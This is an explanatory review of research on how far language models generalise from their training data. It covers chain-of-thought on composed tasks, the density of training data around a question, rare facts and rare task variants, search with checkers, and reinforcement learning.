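*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for models that wrote out their steps. The researchers trained language models from scratch on short strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Applying F1 to APPL gives NCCY, and applying F2 to NCCY gives CCYN.

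Two operations, F1 and F2, can be arranged in four two-step sequences if repeats are allowed. The models trained on three of these sequences and solved every new problem of those types, but scored 0.01% on the fourth. When the missing sequence was F1 twice, they always wrote the correct intermediate string and then almost always gave a wrong answer. For example, given APPL, they wrote NCCY and then typically continued as if the next operation were F2. Only F2 had followed F1 in their training data, so the data was consistent with the rule "after F1, do F2".

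Models trained only on F1 followed by F2 made the opposite mistake when tested on the reverse order. They got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong, because they kept writing the steps in the order used in training. The answers were still right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. When Zhao and colleagues paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, so that order mattered, accuracy on the unseen order was zero.

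Zhao and colleagues also varied the length and format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings got nothing right on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced more symbols in the prompt. The format results are harder to interpret because some of these changes alter the problem itself, such as deleting a letter from the string that no model could recover.

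Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of data to test whether this applies to larger models. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations, but on a new combination Llama3 scored 8.5% and Qwen3 scored 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored zero on one-step problems and almost zero on three-step ones.

Large models may not fail this badly in ordinary use. Before fine-tuning, the models could only guess at problems in this invented notation, so the experiment measured what they learned from one narrow data set, not what they could do with everything they had learned before. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may miss much of the richness of natural language, and that outsiders cannot compare test questions with the training data of commercial models.

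The models quickly learned to handle the missing operations when the researchers included a tiny share of examples of them, about 0.015%, in further training. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their view that chain-of-thought works only close to the training data. The result could also mean that the models had already learned most of what they needed and lacked only evidence of how to combine it.

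### What changes with more operations

Two operations allow only four combinations, so a model can fit the training data without learning to treat each instruction separately. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used six operations in sequences of two to six steps. They trained small transformers on 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested them on the rest. For two steps, they trained on about 29 of the 36 possible pairs, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained on three of four. Models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect on the unseen sequences. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the number of distinct combinations matters a great deal.

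Models that gave only the final answer scored zero on new sequences of every length when each operation replaced letters according to its own random table. They often did surprisingly well with more natural operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Pruthi and colleagues traced the difference to "composition equivalence", where different sequences of operations compute the same function. For example, sorting a string and then keeping its vowels gives the same result as keeping the vowels and then sorting them. A model that has learned one of these sequences can solve the other without combining anything new.

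In one experiment, researchers varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training data. Accuracy was close to zero when none did and about 80% when all did. Success on unseen combinations can therefore be misleading, because a sequence may be missing from the training data but do the same thing as one that is there.

Models that wrote out their steps had a different weakness. They depended on module coverage, which is how well the training data cover the positions and neighbours each operation has in the test. To measure the mismatch at one position, Pruthi and colleagues multiply each operation's probability in testing by the logarithm of its ratio to the probability in training, and add up the results. They then average over positions. The measure is zero if the two distributions are identical. If two operations each open half the test sequences, but one opens only 5% of the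 training sequences and the other opens the rest, the measure is 0.83 for that position. It is infinite if one of them never came first in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the average rose, whether or not the models wrote out their steps. This also helps explain why the models struggled when sequences were much longer or shorter than in training, since operations then appeared in unfamiliar positions.

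Pruthi and colleagues then looked for composition equivalence in real code. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that includes several programs for the same task. With the same amount of fine-tuning data, accuracy rose substantially if the data included other programs for the test tasks, but only slightly if it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings made no real difference, so the model wasn't just recognising names.

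This is real generalisation, because the test programs were written differently from the ones in the training data, but it is narrower than being able to work out what an unfamiliar program does. The model improved on a few functions that had no equivalent in the fine-tuning data. Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gain, because they could not control how else the programs differed. Llama3-8B is a small, older model, and frontier models have since proved new theorems, so its limits may not apply to them.

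### Diverse data and abstract rules

A model that has learned an abstract rule can apply it to symbols it has not seen together. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied how such rules arise. Each of their prompts uses arbitrary symbols to give one example of a pattern and the start of a second example. With words in place of the symbols, one prompt could be "sun moon sun, cat dog", where the next word should be "cat" because the pattern is ABA. After "sun moon moon, cat dog", it should be "dog" because the pattern is ABB.

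A model can get many of these right without representing the pattern itself, so Li and Webb also tested its internal values. They calculated the average values at the third symbol for ABA prompts and for ABB prompts. Then they gave the model a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from its internal values and added the ABB average. If the model uses an abstract representation of the pattern, its answer should switch to the ABB answer, whatever the symbols are. The flip rate is their term for the share of prompts on which the answer switches.

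The flip rate depended heavily on the diversity of the training data. It was close to zero with 200 different training examples and 100% with 100,000. With two million examples, the rate was zero for a vocabulary of 50 symbols, 5% for 100 symbols and close to 100% for 500 or more. With 100 symbols, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

The abstract mechanism appeared when the vocabulary was large, even though the training data then covered a much smaller share of the possible prompts. A simple count of neighbours would predict the opposite. With 50 symbols there are about 11 million possible prompts, so two million examples include almost a fifth of them. With 10,000 symbols, the same number of examples includes about one in ten billion. The larger vocabulary probably helped because a model could no longer rely on what it had learned about individual symbols.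 Models with small vocabularies did eventually develop the mechanism, but only long after they had learned to give the right answers.

The benefit of a large vocabulary showed in the models' answers on a harder test. Li and Webb trained some models on data in which each symbol appeared only as A or only as B, then swapped the roles in the test. Models trained with 100 symbols failed, but those trained with a large vocabulary answered correctly, even though every symbol was in a role it had never had in training.

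The architecture made little difference. A plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as long as the transformer to learn the task. But in the experiment with a single handwritten 7, the architecture largely determined what a network learned. Architecture may matter less when the training data is diverse.

These were small models on controlled tasks, and they reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier research had found in large language models. They learned to infer a pattern in a similar way but applied it differently. Li and Webb did get similar results on another task, in which the model had to remember which attribute belonged to which name.

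### Seeing more can teach the wrong rule

Diversity helps partly because it makes shortcuts fail during training. Another way to block a shortcut is to hide the information it uses. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary chain-of-thought, in which the model can read everything written so far, with a recursive model. The recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh context containing only that subproblem, and passes back only the answer.

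For new problems like those in training, theory gives little reason to prefer either. Yang and colleagues consider an idealised learner that picks the shortest rule that fits its examples. If the true rule takes L bits to describe and there are m training examples, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's error rate is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If a rule can be described in 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples are enough to learn it with an error below 0.7%, with 95% confidence. A transformer that reads the whole text can imitate the recursive model with a description that is longer only by a roughly constant factor.

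But the guarantee covers only inputs from the training distribution, and the shortest rule that fits the examples may not be the right one. Suppose a model has to accept only strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If no training string has more than four digits, the only correct ones are 01 and 0011. Memorising those two may be simpler than learning to count, but it fails on longer strings. A model that can see more text has more such shortcuts available.

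Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on nested arithmetic problems with answers from 0 to 9, then tested them on problems whose written-out solutions were longer than any in training.

| Length of solution, as a multiple of the training limit | Whole text visible | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
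| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

With the whole text visible, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing once solutions were twice as long as those in training. The recursive model lost accuracy mainly on the longest problems, where some of the separate contexts were longer than any it had trained on.

To test whether shortcuts could cause such failures, the researchers trained the models on data in which a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. This was no longer true in the test. The accuracy of the model that could see the whole text fell from 100% to 7%, and 93% of its answers were copies of the value from inside the calculation. The recursive model still got 87% right.

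This is consistent with the finding that chain-of-thought reduces the data a model needs. The recursive model also writes out its steps, but it differs in the text it can use as input while doing so. Its advantage depends on someone dividing the training solutions into subproblems correctly, and it isn't guaranteed to work on kinds of subproblem that were not in its training data.

### What the training data have to contain

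*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that a model can combine familiar parts in new ways under certain conditions. The main condition is that if a new problem requires several parts to share a value, the training data must already contain a value compatible with all of them. The exact combination can be new, but the proof does not apply if two parts have never had a value in common. In experiments, the researchers left a skill out of the training data and added it back later. Practising the skill alone did not restore performance on many-step problems, and the models needed examples that used it together with other skills.

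Models have trouble with "jump" in SCAN because the training data show the verb only on its own, never combined with other words. The results on k-coverage also fit this explanation, since a model can use a part in new places only after the part has shared several contexts with others that behave the same way. Repeating the same few combinations adds no new contexts. The data also have to vary irrelevant details, such as which symbol fills which role or where an operation comes in a sequence, because otherwise a model can fit the data with a rule that depends on those details. Written-out steps reduce the number of examples needed, but in the work of Zhao and colleagues they did not make up for having too few combinations to distinguish one operation from another.

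The storm-removal experiment with FourCastNet fits the same condition, at least loosely, because the model forecast strong cyclones much better when its training data included very low pressure and tropical winds together in other oceans.

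## Does nearby training data predict where a language model will be right?

In controlled composition tasks, researchers choose the training data, so they know exactly which examples are near a test question. To study an ordinary language model, they have to search billions of passages and decide which ones count as near. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) estimated how dense the training data was around each test question, then checked whether the model did better where the data was denser.

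### Estimating density around a question

They used an embedding model, a small separate network that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings become nearby points. They then calculated a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each of the n training texts and averages the heights of the bumps at the question x:

density(x) = (1/n) × [K(x, x₁) + K(x, x₂) + … + K(x, xₙ)].

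In the usual bell-shaped version, the height K falls with the distance d between two texts as exp(−d²/2h²). The bandwidth h determines how quickly a text stops counting as near. A training text at a distance of 0.3 from the question counts 1% as much as an exact copy of the question when the bandwidth is 0.1, and 84% as much when it is 0.5.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues picked 1,000 of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo reword each one three times. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 100,000 practice questions, mixing in up to three rewordings of each test question, with or without an exact copy. Both the estimated density of training data around these test questions and the model's accuracy on them rose. Their regression coefficients suggest that an exact copy multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9, and three rewordings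 by about 1.8. Either would raise a 60% chance of a right answer to roughly 73%.

This was an intervention, so it is good evidence that nearby text can cause right answers, at least when the nearby text is the same question reworded. Less closely related questions mattered much less. When the researchers removed all the practice questions on one broad subject, density fell as expected, but accuracy changed little and inconsistently. Removing mathematics questions seemed to affect biology more than it should have. Llama 2 had probably learned a lot about every subject before fine-tuning, which would explain why removing a few thousand questions made so little difference.

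Kirchenbauer and colleagues also looked at the natural variation in a full training set. They split the training data of Pythia 6.9B into 3.5 billion overlapping passages of about 50 words and found the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each test text. They measured the model's performance by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. For random passages from the training data, perplexity clearly fell as the density of the neighbours rose. For MMLU, density had no reliable relation to the perplexity of the questions, but the correct answers had slightly lower perplexity in denser regions. For OpenOrca, another collection of questions, density was related to the perplexity of the questions but not of the answers.

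We can't tell from these results how much of the variation density explains. *LMD3* says in its abstract that density explains a significant fraction of the variance in perplexity, but it reports coefficients and p-values for its regressions, not the share of variance explained, and it calls the effect small. With 10,000 passages, even a very weak relation can have a tiny p-value.

The standard formula was also the wrong measure at this scale. It averages over every passage, and the 1,000 nearest neighbours are less than one in three million of them, so their contribution almost disappears. The rest of the estimate depends on how close a text is to random passages, and closer texts had slightly higher perplexity, if anything. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a text fairly close to all the passages may not be especially close to any of them.

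### Rare facts and rare numbers

The relation is much clearer when researchers count the documents that contain a particular fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

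Counting the documents that mention both names is a rough measure. The researchers read a sample of 300 of these documents and found that a third contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, this count worked better than counting either name alone. Training data can contain plenty of text about Dante and about Florence but very little about the link between them. Among questions where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about either one no longer predicted accuracy.

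This evidence is correlational, and questions about obscure facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so this mostly rules out the possibility that the questions about obscure facts were confusing.

Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a public collection of web text, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those with few, because the model had already done badly on them. Removing the documents cut the training data by 30% and made the second model slightly worse in general, but that can't easily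 explain the much larger loss on well-covered questions.

Frequency also seems to matter for arithmetic, where a model could in principle use a rule. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J-6B to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. Given two worked examples, it got 36% right on average, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth. Even the rarer numbers had appeared millions of times in the training data.

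Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. Small and round numbers are probably more common in text and easier to multiply, so some of the gap may have little to do with training. The gap was much smaller where the model was better at the task. On addition, where the model averaged 88%, the gap was 17 points. On converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the model reached 100% after 16 examples and the gap disappeared.

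### Common and rare versions of the same task

To separate rarity from difficulty, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on common and rare versions of a task that need the same steps. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on internet forums for hiding spoilers, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on every shift other than 1, 3 and 13.

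Other tasks gave the same pattern:

| Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Calculate (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | Calculate (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Write in Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | The same with the ending "-uv" | 39% | 13% |

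Sorting also provided a check. In a large public collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but mentions of ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% on one numerical order and 80% on the other, so it could evidently sort in reverse when the training data contained enough examples.

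The researchers varied the task but not the training data. OpenAI has not published that data, so the researchers had to estimate frequencies from public text. Accuracy also didn't track these frequencies perfectly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the public text, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

How common the answer is mattered too, even though a cipher has only one right answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

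P(input | output) × P(output).

When a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several outputs seem possible, and it tends to produce the more common one. How common an output is would make no difference if the model had learned the cipher perfectly, because only one output would fit the input. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in scrambled order. With a shift of 2, it decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it", which keeps roughly the same sentence structure but changes the content.

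A year later the same group tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that most of the gaps between common and rare versions of a task had closed. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when forming them from second letters.

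Some gaps returned when the task got harder. When every word in the list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it sorted substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less probable. Across the cipher examples, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

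The model also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, although its accuracy was nearly the same on both versions. In each of the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number of tokens on both versions.

### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one assumption of a familiar task but kept its procedure the same. In base 9, for instance, 27 + 35 is 63, because the right-hand column carries at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base 10 but only 23% of them in base 9. It could usually name the number after a given one in base 9, so it hadn't simply misunderstood the instruction.

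| GPT-4 on two-digit addition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| Step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

Without worked examples, accuracy was higher in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so how often a rule appears in text seems to have mattered more here than its similarity to the usual rule. For guitar chords, accuracy depended mostly on similarity. It generally fell as the researchers moved the tuning further from the standard one, except for one alternative tuning that many guitarists use.

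The drop appeared in very different tasks. GPT-4 worked out the result of 74% of short Python programs, but only 25% when it had to assume that lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 88% to 54%, close to guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped starting places.

Wu and colleagues think reasoning and recitation lie on a continuum, and they don't conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting. It did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and the better it did on an original task, the better it usually did on the altered version. The results with worked examples support this view, because 16 examples could hardly have taught base 9 to a model with no general idea of addition.

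All these tests used models released between 2021 and 2024, so we can't tell from them how large any such gap is in current models. The o1 results suggest that finding one requires questions hard enough that the model makes mistakes, because if it gets nearly everything right, the test can't show which questions are harder for it.

### Why density is hard to use as a guide

A number indicating how far to trust each answer would be useful. One obstacle is that most companies don't publish their training data, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that full access is increasingly rare. Public text can partly stand in for it. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts in five public collections, gathered in different ways, and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one is likely to be rare in the others. But public text gives no information about data that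 a company has bought, written or generated itself.

The choice of embedding is a more basic problem. The embedding model in *LMD3* groups texts by topic and wording, which may not determine whether the answer is right. A request to decode a shift of 2 looks almost identical to a request to decode a shift of 3, so most embedding models would probably place them close together. GPT-4 scored 2% on the first and 76% on the second. A useful measure would have to place them far apart, but it's hard to know that in advance without knowing how the model solves the task.

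Smaller choices also affect the estimate. In the *LMD3* experiments, a narrow bandwidth separated leaked questions from the rest much better than a wide one. The researchers also had to choose the length of each training passage. If a passage were a whole book, one relevant sentence would barely affect its position, and if it were one word, nearly every question would seem well covered. They didn't have the resources to try other lengths. They also cite a 2023 study by Yauney, Reif and Mimno, which found that none of the many measures it tried of similarity between training and test data was enough to explain performance across benchmarks.

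Even the altered-rule tests don't fully separate rarity from difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues also asked for the notes of well-known tunes in unusual keys. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Low accuracy could come from that extra step, although a model may need it because it learned the tune in only one key.

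Density therefore works best for comparing questions of the same kind. For example, it can help predict which of two people's birthplaces a model is more likely to know. But we can't use it to judge whether a model is more likely to be right on an easy question about a rare subject or a hard question about a common one.

### Success on one unfamiliar test and failure on another

Density is hard to measure, so a simpler approach might be to test the model on some unfamiliar data and assume that it will do about as well on other unfamiliar data. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* using natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned several sizes of two open models, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 examples from one data set, then tested them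 on seven others.

| Accuracy after fine-tuning on SNLI | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, the familiar data set | 96% | 98% |
| MNLI | 86% | 84% |
| SciTail | 77% | 61% |
| PAWS | 50% | 70% |

Guessing would score 50%. The two models do almost equally well on SNLI and MNLI. OPT does much better than OLMo 2 on SciTail, but it does no better than chance on PAWS, where OLMo 2 does fairly well. Someone who had tested only on SciTail would have picked the wrong model for PAWS.

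Boglioni and colleagues also tracked each model's scores during fine-tuning. Scores on all the tests tend to rise together as the model learns the task, so they used the score on familiar data to predict each score on unfamiliar data, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. Suppose the predictions for two tests are 70% and 60%, and the model scores 74% and 57%. The differences are +4 and −3 percentage points. If success on unfamiliar data were a single general ability, the differences for two tests should usually have the same sign.

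They found no such pattern. The leftovers for the same two tests could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and larger models weren't more consistent. The study covers only one kind of task and models with up to 32 billion weights, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had been trained on some of the test data. Still, the result is what one would expect if "out-of-distribution" covers many different directions, each with its own amount of training data.

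Developers may also choose training data that resembles a popular benchmark, which could raise their model's score more than its ability. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion weights. For the first half of training, each model got either varied data or one of two narrower versions of it. One version kept a tenth of the examples and repeated each ten times. For the other, another model rewrote the data in simpler, more common words and converted its programs into a single programming language. All the models then got the same varied data for the second half.

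Zou and colleagues conclude that a model recovers from repetition but that a loss of variety has a lasting effect. Their evidence is weak because they compared the models by the statistics of their weights, not by task performance. Their main measure is the share of weight matrices in a range that earlier work associates with good training. It ended at 78.6% for the varied data, 81.3% for the repeated data and 77.2% for the simplified data. The gap between the varied and simplified data is only 1.4 points, while changing the learning rate on the same varied data lowered the share to 61.2%. Some layer-by-layer measures separated the simplified data more clearly, but the experiment doesn't establish that wider coverage gives better answers.

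Zou and colleagues also compared published models that read both pictures and text. AndesVL-4B scored 96% on questions about scanned documents, and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 95%. On MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, AndesVL-4B scored 27% and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 52%. Narrower training data could explain this pattern, but the models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call the comparison correlational. It better supports the narrower point that a model can score high on one benchmark and low on another.

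### What a user can check

A model's overall score is a limited guide to its accuracy on rare subjects. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in their review of the field, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that current evaluation practices hide how models do on rare knowledge. A model can have a high average score on common questions even if it fails on nearly all the rare ones.

If a model's training data is open, users can search it. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents they come from. A match doesn't prove that the answer is right, since the document may be wrong or about something else. Coverage can still be good when nothing matches, because reworded text also helped in the *LMD3* experiments. For a factual question, the work on document counts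 suggests searching for the subject and the proposed answer together, because even many documents about the subject alone may not help. For a closed model, the same search in a public collection gives a rough idea of how common the fact is.

For a procedure, changing the task slightly is usually more informative. Someone who wants a model to process dates in an unusual format, for example, could give it the same problems in that format and the usual one, and compare the results. If the true accuracies were 80% and 32%, as for GPT-4's sorting, 20 problems of each kind would normally reveal the difference. If they were 90% and 85%, it would take about 350 of each for the gap to be twice its standard error. The problems should also be about as hard as the real ones, since o1's gaps appeared only on harder versions. The results of Boglioni and colleagues are a reason to test the particular change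 that matters instead of relying on a general robustness score.

The length of a model's reasoning may be another hint, if the service reports it. An unusually long chain of reasoning on a simple request could mean that the request is unfamiliar, as it did for o1 on ciphers and acronyms. But o1 used no extra tokens on the rare versions of the other tasks, so a short chain doesn't show that a request is familiar.

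Users can also add some of the missing information. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model a relevant document made it depend less on how often the fact had appeared in training, though the search system that finds the document may work less well for rare facts. Worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 arithmetic from 39% to 88%. For tasks with an exact procedure, such as ciphers, McCoy and colleagues suggest letting the model run code. A program's output doesn't depend on how common the answer is, although the model still has to write the program correctly.

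## If models generalise narrowly, how have they produced new mathematics?

Much of the evidence so far suggests that models are most reliable near their training data. Yet in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. No proof existed before then, so Claude's training data could not have contained one.

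The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that the proof establishes the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs accepted it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports an earlier success in July, when Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials.

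Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose quickly. The benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, but leading models scored under 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists the 100% as the model's score.

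The standard and adapted setups differ in how much information the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on both. The model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard setup, and over 98% at both effort levels with the adapted one.

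At least three explanations could reconcile these successes with narrow generalisation. Search may assemble new results from familiar steps, models may have learned general procedures, or developers may have widened the training data until such tasks were at least somewhat familiar. More than one could be true.

### Search with a reliable checker

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Anyone who asks it once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. But if a program can recognise a right answer, it can sample many attempts and discard the failures. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

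1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 10% over 1,000 attempts and over 99.99% over 100,000. A model's answer coverage is the probability it gives to correct answers before further training or search. This describes the model's outputs, whereas the coverage discussed so far describes the training examples around a question.

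Checking each step helps even more. If a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, about one complete attempt in a million succeeds. If a checker tests every step before the model continues, each step takes two attempts on average, so the whole proof takes about 40 single-step attempts. This assumes that the checker can identify the right step. Lean can only confirm that a step is valid, and a valid step may not help complete the proof, so the model or a person still has to choose a promising route.

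For the Riemann hypothesis, a person made some of those choices. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he began with a simpler setting and then steered the work towards one where he thought two ideas could be combined. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Much of this sounds like combining known parts, but that suggestion may have been new. The Lean community blog says mathematicians still have to explain the "new ideas" in the proof.

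Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied how ordinary training on text produces answer coverage. They compare the probability of a response y to a prompt x in the training distribution, π(y|x), with the probability that the model gives it, π̂(y|x). Their coverage profile is the share of responses from the training distribution that the model makes at least N times too unlikely:

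Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N].

If a good response has a probability of 1% in the data and 0.001% in the model, the ratio is 1,000, so the response counts as missing at N = 100 but not at N = 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that a small coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for success when a checker picks the best of about N attempts.

Chen and colleagues also show why a model can have good coverage of long answers. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of training error, adds up the error on every token, so it tends to grow with answer length. A guarantee based on it would require exponentially more attempts as answers get longer. They prove that the coverage profile can avoid this dependence on length, and it did so in their experiments on a graph problem. In the same experiments, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's overall fit to the data kept improving.

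The theory assumes that the training distribution already assigns reasonable probability to good answers. This can't be true of a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it could be true of the individual steps if they resemble arguments that mathematicians have written many times.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Models can also search during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If this only strengthens answers the model could already produce, its answer coverage before reinforcement learning limits what it can achieve afterwards.

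*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems they solve at least once in k attempts (pass@k). The models solved more problems on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the share solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for an original model with 32 billion weights than for its trained version.

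Some of these successes could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, a competition used in such tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they solved. On one easier benchmark, the original model solved 25 such problems and produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

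Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why training may stop at this limit. A common method gives the model several attempts at a problem and scores each one relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so training makes the successful one more likely. If all eight fail, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, but every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. At a success rate of one in 10,000, more than 99.9% of groups of eight would contain no success.

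Cai and colleagues got past this by adding a few solutions from a teacher model to problems near the limit, then continuing with reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points compared with the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied new information, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend a model's abilities.

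A controlled experiment suggests that further practice can, under limited conditions, extend the range of problems a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Further practice never raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, on problems of this length. But when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved. Guessing can't explain the gain, because an answer counted only if every reasoning step was right.

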